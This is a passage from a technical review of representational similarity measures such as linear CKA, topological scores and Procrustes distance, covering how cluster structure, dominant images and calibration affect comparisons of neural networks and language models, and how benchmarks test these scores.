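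The results also held on images other than clean CIFAR-10. On versions with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the original convolutional network averaged 66.0% accuracy, and the three networks retrained with linear CKA averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%. The altered maps of the wide networks also kept their new form on microscope images of lymph nodes, which look very different from the training photographs.

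Davari and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the last hidden layer in the retrained network with the "all layers similar" map. Part of one class had moved far from everything else. Some of its images lay at about 150 on the first component, whereas in the original network all images had been within roughly 40 of the centre. The retraining had produced a subset translation even though the training objective had no term for clusters.

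This probably raises CKA in the same way as the shared distant cluster described earlier. But the plot shows only one layer of one network, so it does not establish that the other maps arose this way, least of all those with dissimilar layers.

### How much of the function stayed fixed

Two networks with similar accuracies, such as 85.9% and 85.4%, can still compute different functions, because they can make their errors on different images. Training on the original outputs discourages this, but the accuracies alone do not show how often the two networks disagree.

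With ten classes, the predicted probabilities depend on at most nine directions in the last hidden layer, which has at least 64 units in this network. A cluster could move any distance along the remaining directions without changing any prediction, but the move could affect another task that uses the same layer.

In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) studied whether networks with similar outputs must also have similar representations when there are more labels than dimensions, as in most language models. They compared training a student network to match a teacher's logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, with the usual method of minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' probabilities. They proved that if the logits are close enough, the representations are nearly linear transformations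 of each other. Close probabilities give no useful guarantee of this kind, because a large change in the representation may affect only labels that already have almost no probability.

In distillation experiments, students trained with KL divergence matched the teacher's predictions but could lose concepts that a linear classifier could find in the teacher's representation. The networks with altered CKA maps could have lost similar information about their inputs, and accuracy on ten classes would not reveal it. The experiments that altered the maps therefore show that CKA changed greatly while performance on one task hardly changed, but they do not show that the networks' function stayed the same.

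### Does ordinary training move clusters like this?

These experiments do not show how often such shifts occur in practice, because Davari and colleagues either moved the points themselves or trained the network towards a chosen map. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the manipulations as "targeted attacks" on the score. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or recent work that uses it, and that some of the problematic transformations may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when researchers do not know how a model was produced, as with many downloadable pretrained models. They also argue that similar shifts can occur naturally, citing the dominant inputs found in wide networks.

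Ordinary training can change the order of clusters without deliberate interference. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with only two units in the last hidden layer and compared two training runs. In one, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the runs was only 0.55.

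The result may not carry over to wider layers. When ten clusters are arranged around one another in a plane, a linear map usually cannot undo a change in their order, but in nine or more dimensions it often can, which would keep the canonical correlations high. The two networks' predictions also differed substantially despite their similar losses, with an average KL divergence of about 1.1.

In other comparisons of ordinary networks, the choice of score seems to matter less. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) re-examined a finding, originally based on linear CKA, that networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs have similar representations. Other similarity measures gave largely the same result, so CKA's sensitivity to moved clusters is unlikely to explain the finding.

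Researchers have also deliberately trained networks to be dissimilar, which helps to show whether a lower score brings a change in behaviour. In *Exploring new ways* (2023), each new network had to learn features at an intermediate layer that linear regression could not predict from earlier networks. Chance-corrected agreement between the networks' errors fell by only 3 to 7 percentage points, but this was enough to improve their accuracy as a group. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, penalised CKA between networks in a group. Linear classifiers using the resulting image features did substantially better on unfamiliar data than classifiers using features from groups that differed only in their random starting weights. In language modelling, no version of the penalty helped. A lower CKA can therefore come with useful new features, but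 does not guarantee them.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* avoided CKA as a training penalty because irrelevant activity alone can lower it. It instead penalised the new network if its activity could linearly predict the old network's activity. On a task that required adding up a noisy signal over time, the new network used oscillations, while ordinarily trained networks settled along lines of stable states.

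### Should the distance between clusters count?

Whether the class-translation result is a failure of CKA depends on whether changing the distance between clusters makes representations meaningfully different. Kornblith and colleagues had argued that it does, partly because gradient descent, the standard training method, learns first along the directions with the highest variance. A new classifier trained on the altered layer would learn to pick out the distant class early and might take longer to learn the others. An existing classifier could work equally well on the original and altered layers even though they differ as starting points for further learning.

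*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives a more exact defence. Suppose a downstream neuron forms a weighted sum of a layer's units, called a readout, to match a target value for each input. The best weights are those that give the strongest match, subject to a penalty on large weights. If X is the centered representation and z is the list of targets, these weights are proportional to X′z, and the readout is proportional to XX′z. Harvey and colleagues prove that linear CKA is the average agreement between two networks' readouts over random, uncorrelated targets, scaled so that identical networks score 1.

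Distance matters here because a readout needs smaller weights to distinguish clusters that are farther apart. If one direction is ten times as wide as another and correlates equally well with the target, it gets ten times the weight. Its activity is also ten times as large, so it contributes a hundred times as much to the readout. Mean squared canonical correlation has the same interpretation, but with a penalty on the size of the readout instead of on the weights, which removes the advantage of wide directions.

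In the example of ten equidistant clusters, suppose the target is membership of the first cluster. Up to a constant factor, the readout is 0.45 for inputs in that cluster and −0.05 for all others. After the tenth cluster moves ten spacings away, at right angles to the rest, the readout is 1.45 for the first cluster, 0.95 for the eight that stayed in place and −9.05 for the distant one. Most of the variation in the readout now comes from the distant cluster, which is why CKA falls to 0.35. But the readout for the first cluster is still exactly 0.5 higher than for the eight unmoved clusters, and a threshold between 0.95 and 1.45 separates the first cluster perfectly from all the others.

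The difference that CKA measures matters for a system that relies on this kind of readout and has noise or limited weights, but not for one that only has to put each input on the correct side of a boundary. The defence also depends on averaging over random targets, most of which correspond to no task anyone would want to solve. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers with a particular task in mind could compare the readouts for that task instead.

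Conversely, a high score does not guarantee that two systems encode task variables equally well. When *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* optimised artificial data to resemble neural recordings, CKA could approach 1 before the data encoded the task variables as well as the recordings did. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that CKA and related scores were never meant to establish that two systems work by the same mechanism.

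Even if a similarity score should take distance into account, a score near 0 is hard to justify for the class-translation test. Moving one of ten clusters leaves the other nine arranged exactly as before, so 36 of the 45 distances between clusters stay the same, as do all the distances inside each cluster. A reader who sees a CKA near 0 will wrongly conclude that the two layers have almost nothing in common.

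## What CKA reports when trained networks are compared

In the tests described so far, researchers altered the clusters on purpose. In an ordinary comparison, they train or download two networks, run the same inputs through both and compute a score. Clusters still affect the result because the inputs usually belong to classes and some networks place a small group of inputs far from the rest.

### Shared classes, unrelated images

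Suppose two image classifiers process the same images, and X and Y are the centered representations. Let X̄ be the matrix in which every image has the average activations of its class, and let U contain each image's deviation from that average, so that X = X̄ + U. Splitting Y in the same way into Ȳ + V gives

X′Y = X̄′Ȳ + U′V.

The two mixed products are zero because the deviations within each class add up to zero, so every covariance between a unit in one network and a unit in the other is the sum of a between-class part and a within-class part. CKA squares these covariances, so its numerator also contains a cross term between the two parts. The cross term is zero if, in at least one of the networks, images deviate from their class average only at right angles to the directions that separate the classes.

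Now let both networks have the same ten equidistant class averages, with equally many images in each class, and let these averages account for half the variance. The other half is spread evenly over 100 further directions, and an image's deviation in one network is unrelated to its deviation in the other. If the total variance is 1, each of the nine class directions has variance 1/18 and each of the others has 1/200. Only the class directions match, so

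CKA = 9 × (1/18)² / (9 × (1/18)² + 100 × (1/200)²) = 1/1.09 ≈ 0.92.

The representations in these networks have only class membership in common. With enough images, linear CKA computed within a single class would be 0. SVCCA would be about 0.08, because it keeps 107 directions and only nine of them match. With 100 images per class, the overlap between lists of ten nearest neighbours would be about 0.10, because each image's neighbours would be a random selection from its own class.

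The table shows the same calculation for other divisions of the variance. In every case, the networks share their class averages, and the rest of their variance is unrelated.

| Share of variance between classes | Rest spread over 10 directions | Over 100 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

CKA ranges from 0.01 to 0.99 although the networks have the same thing in common each time. It is highest when the unrelated variance is spread over many directions, because the formula squares the variance along each direction.

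*Dogs aren't Cars*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, argues that this happens in real comparisons of vision models. It says that when the images span many categories, the categorical part dominates, and CKA mostly measures whether two models are competent at the same task. The models that aligned most tightly under CKA were the lowest-capacity models in the pool. The paper attributes this "capacity-forced convergence" to small models lacking the capacity for an idiosyncratic representation, which leaves them with the distinctions that any competent classifier makes. Restricting the images to dog breeds revealed differences between architectures that the wider set had hidden.

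The table partly supports this reading. Other things being equal, small models should score lower if they spread their unrelated variance over fewer directions. Their high scores therefore suggest that classes account for more of their variance, or that the models agree more about individual images. Comparing the small models with each other on dog breeds alone would help distinguish these explanations.

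The paper's claim that the restriction to dogs removes the categorical signal "entirely" is too strong for many models. ImageNet, a large photograph collection widely used for training, has 118 dog classes, so a network trained on it learns to separate breeds. The restriction removes the distinction between dogs and cars, but two such networks could still have a high CKA because both separate poodles from terriers.

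By contrast, in an earlier test, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately for the images of each CIFAR-10 class and found that the average of the ten values was similar to CKA on all images. In the example with a score of 0.92, this within-class average would have been 0. The similarity between the networks they tested therefore extended beyond class membership.

The two findings are compatible because Kornblith and colleagues compared networks of one design that differed only in their starting weights, while *Dogs aren't Cars* compared different architectures. Images of one class can also vary along the directions that separate the classes. For example, two networks may agree on which cats look more like dogs, and this agreement counts as within-class even though it lies along the directions that separate the classes.

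Measuring within-class CKA also requires many images. Shi and colleagues prove that if the pairing between two representations is random, the average linear CKA is the geometric mean of their participation ratios divided by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. For unrelated deviations spread over 100 directions, this chance level is about 0.09 with 1,000 images in the class and about 0.50 with 100. A researcher who splits a dataset into small classes could therefore find considerable within-class CKA between networks whose within-class deviations are unrelated.

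### A few images that dominate

A group of inputs much smaller than a typical class can also determine the score. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) computed CKA between all pairs of layers in residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers. In narrow, shallow networks, the CKA map had a fine checkerboard pattern. In wide or deep ones, it had a large square where many consecutive layers had CKA close to 1 with one another, which they called the block structure. This structure depended on a network's size relative to its training data, so narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

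In each layer of the block, a single direction explained most of the variance. When one direction dominates in each of the two layers being compared, the weighted formula reduces to the squared correlation between the inputs' coordinates along those two directions. The layers in the block shared this dominant direction, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed it, the block almost disappeared.

Comparisons between training runs gave the opposite result. Networks with the same design but different starting weights all had a block, but the representations in those blocks were highly dissimilar from one network to another. Layers outside the blocks were more similar across networks. If these scores are taken at face value, large networks seem to learn representations in their middle and late layers that differ greatly between training runs.

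Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant direction to a small group of images that looked alike. Most images had small coordinates along this direction, but those in the group had coordinates orders of magnitude above the median. In one 164-layer network the group's images had blue backgrounds, and in another network of the same design they had white ones. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white images had much less effect on it.

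When Nguyen and colleagues removed the 10% most dominant images from the comparison, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough. Only the images used to compute CKA changed; the networks stayed the same.

This is subset translation, though nobody has altered the representations. Suppose 1% of the images lie ten units from the centre in a direction of their own, while the others lie about one unit from the centre and have a participation ratio of 20. Linear CKA between two networks is then 0.05 if they place a different 1% far away but represent everything else identically, and 0.95 if they place the same 1% far away and agree on nothing else. These values are calculated rather than measured, but they illustrate how layers inside a block can be nearly identical by CKA while blocks from different runs appear unrelated.

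The group of dominant images can also change during training. In a 110-layer network, some block structure was visible after the first epoch, and the CKA map looked much the same after epoch 20 of 300. The dominant images kept changing for much longer, and the representations in the block remained quite unlike the final ones, especially in the first half of training. When the activations of one image that would end up dominant dropped sharply, the network's similarity to its final state dropped too. A researcher who plotted CKA with the final network over time could mistake a switch in the dominant images from one background colour to another for a general reorganisation of the layer.

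RBF and cosine kernels were also sensitive to the dominant images, although the linear kernel produced the strongest blocks. Removing those images eliminated the blocks with every kernel tested.

The high scores inside a block did, however, correctly identify layers that contributed little. In the 2020 experiments, linear classifiers trained on successive layers improved little within the block, and deleting some of its layers barely affected accuracy as long as the shortcuts stayed in place. CKA's low scores between training runs are harder to interpret, because responding more strongly to blue or white backgrounds may have little to do with how a network recognises a ship.

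Changes to training can also weaken the effect. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty whenever one direction explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. This eliminated the block without reducing accuracy, and produced small gains on CIFAR-100 and with limited training data. It also made representations from different runs more similar, which suggests that the dominant images had been hiding some agreement between runs. Randomly changing the colours of the training images weakened the blocks too.

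These experiments used large networks trained on relatively small image datasets. They show that ordinary training can produce the kind of distant group that linear CKA is most sensitive to, but they do not show how common such groups are in models trained on far more data.

### Seventeen language models

Wang and Hu compared 17 language models using a procedure adapted from REEF, a 2024 method for "fingerprinting" models. Fingerprinting tests whether one model derives from another, for instance when a developer suspects someone has copied a model without acknowledgement. REEF runs the same texts through both models, records their internal representations and measures the similarity with CKA. A high score is evidence that the models share an origin.

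Wang and Hu sampled 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the last token (word fragment) of each pair. They also used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated toxic and harmless statements. They compared all the layers within each model and the sixth layer between models.

CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs of models outside the Llama family, including pairs from different developers, so it did little to distinguish Qwen models from Mistral or InternLM models. Scores from NTS, the rank correlation of the order in which points merge into clusters, varied more. NTS maps of the layers within each model also showed a consistent pattern in each of the four families examined, while CKA maps showed one only for InternLM.

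The most striking case was a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on the larger model's outputs. Its CKA with the Qwen2.5 family was low, although unrelated models had CKA scores above 0.8. NTS-E, the version of NTS that ranks the lengths of links, scored the distilled model as highly similar to the Qwen2.5 family. Wang and Hu conclude that distillation changed the geometry of the representations but preserved a "topological backbone".

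The other topological score, SRTD-lite, complicates this conclusion. It adds up differences in the distances at which groups merge, and it placed the distilled model further from its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (a score of 80), than it placed two unrelated models, InternLM2.5 and Mistral, from each other (47).

The three longest bars add up to only 1.8 of the 80 and 0.7 of the 47, so removing them would change almost nothing. The extra difference between the distilled model and its parent must be spread over many groups of inputs. Wang and Hu attribute such results to a few very long bars, which can dominate the total. That explanation doesn't fit here, though a single bar did dominate the total in a separate test on another dataset.

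The three scores can all be accurate because they measure different things. If distillation changed the sizes of many distances but largely kept their order, NTS-E would stay high while CKA fell and SRTD-lite rose. The longest bars fit this account. They involve pairs of similar questions with nearly identical answers, such as two questions about which relatives a person may not marry, one about Canada and one about the UK. The two models evidently differ in how tightly they group such near-duplicates.

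The comparison also favours NTS in two ways. Wang and Hu chose the sixth layer because it gave the most discriminative features, and they z-scored the activations before computing NTS, rescaling every unit to the same variance. Without this rescaling, NTS scores were surprisingly low, especially for Llama models. They describe the rescaling only for NTS. If they computed CKA on the original activations, a single unit with very high variance could explain the low CKA score. For example, if one unit held half the variance and the rest had a participation ratio of 20, replacing that unit's activity alone would lower linear CKA to 0.05. Computing CKA on the rescaled activations would be a simple way to check this.

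The saturated scores may have a similar explanation to the one in *Dogs aren’t Cars*. Several of the longest bars connect answers that end in the same words, such as "I have no comment". At the last token in an early layer, models probably group answers partly by their closing words. Two models that both do this would share a cluster structure, which could raise CKA even if they represented the questions quite differently.

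Lineage, meaning where a model's starting weights came from, is the right criterion for a fingerprint, and by that criterion CKA failed on the distilled model. But lineage does not determine how similar two representations should be. Further training may change a model a great deal, as it was meant to do here, and unrelated models may come to resemble each other because they learned from much the same text. A low CKA between a parent and its descendant could therefore accurately reflect how far distillation moved the representation.

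### The last pooling layer of a small network

Wang and Hu also compared ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. They used 5,000 test images and averaged the results over all 45 pairs. CKA and NTS both gave sensible maps, in which the similarity between layers fell with distance. Under SRTD-lite, however, an early layer could be closer to the last layer than a middle layer was.

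At the final pooling layer, NTS and SRTD-lite showed a sharp break that did not appear in the CKA map. This layer averages each feature over all positions in the image, which preserves the feature's overall strength but discards its location. Wang and Hu call the break a functional shift that geometric measures miss.

The high CKA is unsurprising given the covariance formula. Suppose a feature map has 36 positions, and 20% of the variance at each position is common to all positions while the rest is independent. Averaging over positions discards 78% of the total variance, but CKA between the layers before and after pooling is 0.86. This is because the remaining variance lies in one strong direction per feature, while the discarded variance is spread over 35 weak ones. Distances between individual images depend on all of the variance, so scores based on small distances are more likely to change.

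Which result is preferable depends on the question. The classifier at the end of the network uses only the pooled values, so the layers before and after pooling are close to equivalent for classification, and a high CKA is reasonable. But a high CKA would mislead a researcher who wanted to know whether a layer still contains an object's position.

### Are models converging?

The same choice between scores affects the evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that the representations of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model processes images and the other text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested this on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, with 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. For each combination, it took the highest score over all pairs of layers, as the original study had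 done.

Before calibration, both linear CKA and neighbour overlap rose with the capability of the language model. The study then calibrated each score against scores from shuffled image-caption pairs. The correlation between linear CKA and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth showed no alignment after calibration. A test with video models showed the same contrast between linear CKA and neighbour overlap. The study concludes that models' representations are increasingly similar in which inputs are near each other, but not in the distances between them, and calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

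Calibration affects the two scores so differently because only linear CKA has a chance level that varies between models. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the neighbour overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for every model. The linear CKA expected by chance depends on the two models' participation ratios, and is about 0.03 if both are 30 and 0.29 if both are 300. A model whose activity spreads over more directions therefore gets a higher raw CKA even if it shares nothing with the other model.

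A reply by Shi and colleagues considers two other explanations for the contrast. One is that the distances have the same order in both models but different sizes. This would produce the reported pattern, because a change that preserves the order leaves every neighbour list intact but can lower CKA. They tested this by fitting the squared distances in one model to those in the other, first with a straight line and then with a curve of any shape that never falls. Across 136 combinations of models, the curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than the line. A change that preserves the order therefore explains almost none of the discrepancy, and the order of many distances also differs between the models.

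Their other explanation, the protocol, is better supported. The pair of layers with the highest raw CKA may not have the highest chance level. When a study takes the maximum over layers before calibrating it, the correction tends to follow the highest chance level of any pair of layers in the two models. Suppose a small model has a best raw score of 0.30 and a correction threshold of 0.10, and a larger model has a best raw score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20. Calibration divides the excess over the threshold by the largest possible excess. The small model then scores 0.22 and the larger one 0.19, so their order reverses even though neither representation has changed.

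Shi and colleagues measured how maximum CKA changes with model size within four families of language models. A trend score of 1 means that maximum CKA always rises with size, and −1 means that it always falls.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
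| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level rose at least as fast as the raw score, and the trend disappeared, weakened or reversed. In the Pythia family, the raw score rose almost four times as fast as the correction threshold, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues compared a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. The loss of the CKA trend is therefore weak evidence against convergence in the overall arrangement of the inputs, which remains an open question.

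The reply compared only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically convincing trend. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibration would noticeably lower the trend along Pythia, but it did not. They had also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if each pair of layers was calibrated before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88. The order of the two steps therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

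In one case, how the activations were prepared mattered even more. The original study of the hypothesis clipped extreme activations before scaling each input's activation vector to the same length. Removing this clipping changed the trend across the BLOOMZ models at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. A few extreme values could thus reverse the conclusion for both scores, so switching from CKA to neighbour overlap does not remove the problem.

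Calibration also has a limitation when the inputs form classes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes that calibration's statistical guarantees assume the inputs are interchangeable, and that grouped inputs require restricted shuffles. In the example with ten shared class averages, an unrestricted shuffle breaks up the classes, so the chance level is low and the calibrated score stays close to 0.92. Shuffling images only within their classes leaves CKA at about 0.92 every time, so the calibrated score falls to about 0.

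## Benchmarks that check the scores against behaviour or known design

Nobody can say whether a CKA score of 0.3 for two ordinary trained networks is right, because nobody knows how similar the networks really are. A benchmark therefore needs cases with a known answer. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to get one in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity scores. In grounding by prediction, researchers compare the score with the networks' outputs, and two networks that label many inputs differently should get a low similarity. In grounding by design, they train groups of networks in different ways and expect networks from the same group to score as more similar than networks from different groups. The layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues is also grounded by design, because the design of the networks fixes which layers correspond.

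Neither method is perfect. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that similar representations are sufficient for similar function but not necessary, so a low score for two networks that behave alike need not be a mistake. Checking scores against known design assumes that the model families really differ. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tests how well scores separate model families, but acknowledges that this goal comes from human intuition, since models from different families sometimes converge. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also rates scores higher for separating families. If unrelated families shared their cluster structure, a score that detected this would be rated lower.

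### Deleting directions and changing seeds

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed two requirements from statistics. A score should be sensitive, so that it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, so that it does not change otherwise. They compared linear CKA with projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) and the orthogonal Procrustes distance. PWCCA is a variant of CCA that gives more weight to the canonical correlations that account for more of the representation. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, a much older measure, scales two centered point clouds to the same size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and sums the remaining squared distances.

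A test of specificity used five pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Under PWCCA, layer 7 in one model was farther from layer 7 in the other than from any layer in its own model, so the random start affected the score more than even large differences in depth did. CKA did better and could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first model. Procrustes could distinguish layers once they were four or five apart.

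One benchmark tested sensitivity by deleting directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and training a linear classifier on the remaining directions to recognise the sentiment of film reviews. A deletion counted as detected once the score gave a larger distance between the reduced layer and the original than between two models with different random seeds.

| Score | Directions deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
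|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Accuracy was 80% with all 768 of the layer's directions, and guessing would give 50%. CKA therefore did not detect most of the loss in accuracy until only about 23 directions were left.

This follows from the covariance formula. When the deleted directions are those with the least variance, linear CKA between the original and the remainder is the square root of the share of squared variance that remains. Procrustes similarity, defined on a scale from 0 to 1 as one minus half the squared distance, is the square root of the share of variance that remains. If the variances of the 768 directions fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, keeping the top 23 preserves 97% of the squared variance but only 52% of the variance, so CKA is 0.99 and the Procrustes similarity is 0.72.

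The detection thresholds depend on both the response to deletion and the distance between seeds, so Ding and colleagues also ran a test without thresholds. They collected many representations, took the one with the best accuracy on some task as the reference, and checked whether representations farther from it also differed more in accuracy. The table gives Kendall's tau for the language models.

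| What varies | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that defeat word-overlap shortcuts | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
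| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Procrustes can be called a strong baseline because it ranks first or second in every row, but its lead is small. Its average over the language tests is 0.45, against 0.43 for CKA and 0.41 for PWCCA. On image networks it is 0.24 against 0.22 for CKA, and CKA is marginally ahead if Spearman's rank correlation replaces tau. None of the scores is very useful in the last two rows.

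The fourth row also complicates the specificity test. It compares 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned with different seeds, whose accuracy on the difficult sentence pairs ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. PWCCA tracked these differences best, so, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, some of its sensitivity to seeds reflected real differences in behaviour.

### Procrustes on the ten clusters

Procrustes doesn't remedy the problem of changes in cluster structure, although it weights variances less steeply than CKA. In a calculation for the ten equidistant clusters used earlier, Procrustes similarity and linear CKA are both 0.69 when each cluster splits in two, 0.67 when the clusters merge in pairs, and 1/3 in the limit where one cluster moves very far away. Procrustes approaches this limit more slowly. After the cluster has moved two spacings, Procrustes is at 0.90 and CKA at 0.62, and after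 ten spacings they are at 0.52 and 0.35.

The agreement holds only when the directions have equal variance, because then there are no low-variance directions for CKA to underweight. Ding and colleagues' sensitivity test, which deletes directions, measures this underweighting. A score can therefore improve greatly on that test without getting any better at distinguishing a split cluster from a distant one.

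### Six tests in ReSi

ReSi is much broader, with 14 network designs and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its tests compare similarity scores with the predictions of ten networks trained with different seeds. One correlates the similarity of each pair of networks with the difference in their accuracy, and the other with the difference in their individual outputs.

The other four tests check the scores against known design. Three of them group networks by the share of random labels used in training, by how much information about the answer was leaked (such as a coloured dot that gives away an image's class), or by how much the training data was distorted. In the fourth, layers that are close together in one network should be more alike than layers farther apart. Only this test uses intermediate layers. The others use the last hidden layer, where the predictions show directly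 whether training had the intended effect.

No score performs best across all the tests. Overall, CKA ranks first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which measures neighbour overlap, is the best choice for images, and scores based on neighbours also do well on graphs. Procrustes is consistently in the top half. Klabunde and colleagues find that SVCCA doesn't stand out, and that topological scores as a group do worse than those based on neighbours, alignment or tables of similarities.

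The next table shows how much the ranks vary, using published results for one network and dataset per data type: GraphSAGE on a graph of Flickr images, BERT on film reviews, and ResNet-18 on 100 classes of ImageNet. Each cell gives the ranks out of 24 for graphs, text and images, in that order. Tied scores share the best rank.

| Test | Linear CKA | SVCCA | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 10, 10, 1 | 15, 12, 3 | 13, 8, 10 |
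| Difference in outputs | 4, 7, 3 | 16, 8, 8 | 23, 13, 20 |
| Random labels | 6, 7, 1 | 4, 5, 1 | 8, 23, 1 |
| Leaked answers | 1, 13, 1 | 14, 16, 22 | 1, 11, 1 |
| Distorted training data | 11, 2, 5 | 16, 2, 22 | 1, 13, 15 |
| Order of layers | 14, 8, 5 | 23, 20, 15 | 8, 24, 1 |

CKA ranks above SVCCA in 14 of the 18 cases, and above RTD in 10 and below it in five. RTD, which got the order exactly right in the clusters test, ties for first place at ordering the layers of ResNet-18 but comes last at ordering those of BERT.

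The differences in performance behind these ranks range from none to large. With random labels on images, ten scores separate the groups perfectly and share first place. For BERT on the same test, success is measured by the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. With three groups of five networks, guessing would give about 0.29. CKA gets 0.59 and RTD 0.27, so RTD does no better than guessing. On the same film reviews with a larger language model, SmolLM2, CKA gets 0.99 and RTD 0.96, although there were only two groups to separate.

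### Does ReSi change the clusters?

None of the six tests sets the number or arrangement of clusters. Klabunde and colleagues mention the clusters test from *Representation Topology Divergence* as related work, alongside other tests that alter representations without training new models.

The random-label test in *ReSi* comes closest to testing a change in cluster structure. In the text version, described in the appendix, the random labels are drawn from five new labels unrelated to the text. The film reviews have two real labels, positive and negative, so a BERT model trained only on random labels learns to sort its training sentences into five classes instead of two.

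This is still a poor test of the number of clusters, because class membership also changes, from meaningful to arbitrary. In addition, the representations come from sentences outside the training set. A network that has memorised random labels has no rule for assigning new sentences to its five classes, so five clusters may never appear. In the image version, the random labels come from the existing 100 classes, so the number of classes doesn't change.

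In the graph version, each seed has its own random labels, so two networks in the fully random group learn to sort the same nodes differently. If their clusters also differ, the benchmark penalises a score for rating the networks as dissimilar, even though that rating is correct about the clusters. Klabunde and colleagues checked that each group behaved as intended and dropped groups that didn't separate, but they note that networks with the same behaviour can still differ internally.

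### Disagreement and error rate

*Representation Topology Divergence* tested RTD and CKA against the behaviour of image classifiers and reported that RTD tracks that behaviour better than CKA does. The main measure of behaviour was disagreement, the share of images on which two networks predict different labels. The paper divides this share by the average error rate, because less accurate networks disagree more often by chance. CKA should fall as disagreement rises, so the comparison uses 1 − CKA.

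One experiment compared a network at each stage of training with its final state. RTD correlated more strongly with disagreement than 1 − CKA did, at 0.976 versus 0.818 for VGG-11 and 0.971 versus 0.924 for ResNet-20. Another experiment compared ResNet-20's representations of test images before and after increasingly strong distortions. The appendix also reports correlations with the error rate.

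| Distortion | Disagreement: RTD | Disagreement: 1 − CKA | Error rate: RTD | Error rate: 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.966 | 0.927 | 0.982 | 0.966 |
| Blur | 0.982 | 0.913 | 0.963 | 0.999 |
| Loss of colour | 0.990 | 0.928 | 0.856 | 0.958 |
| Hue | 0.978 | 0.927 | 0.935 | 0.944 |
| Zoom | 0.950 | 0.886 | 0.946 | 0.994 |
| Brightness | 0.975 | 0.854 | 0.921 | 0.997 |
| Contrast | 0.936 | 0.851 | 0.937 | 0.998 |
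| Rotation | 0.955 | 0.857 | 0.940 | 0.981 |

RTD does better than 1 − CKA on disagreement for all eight distortions, but worse on the error rate for all except noise. (The gap for hue is smaller than the reported uncertainty.) The same split appears when a network trained on CIFAR-100 is moved to CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 images, RTD scores 0.98 against 0.93 for 1 − CKA on disagreement, but 0.90 against 0.99 on the error rate. The main text reports only disagreement and concludes that RTD outperforms CKA, but the appendix results support this for only one of the two measures of behaviour.

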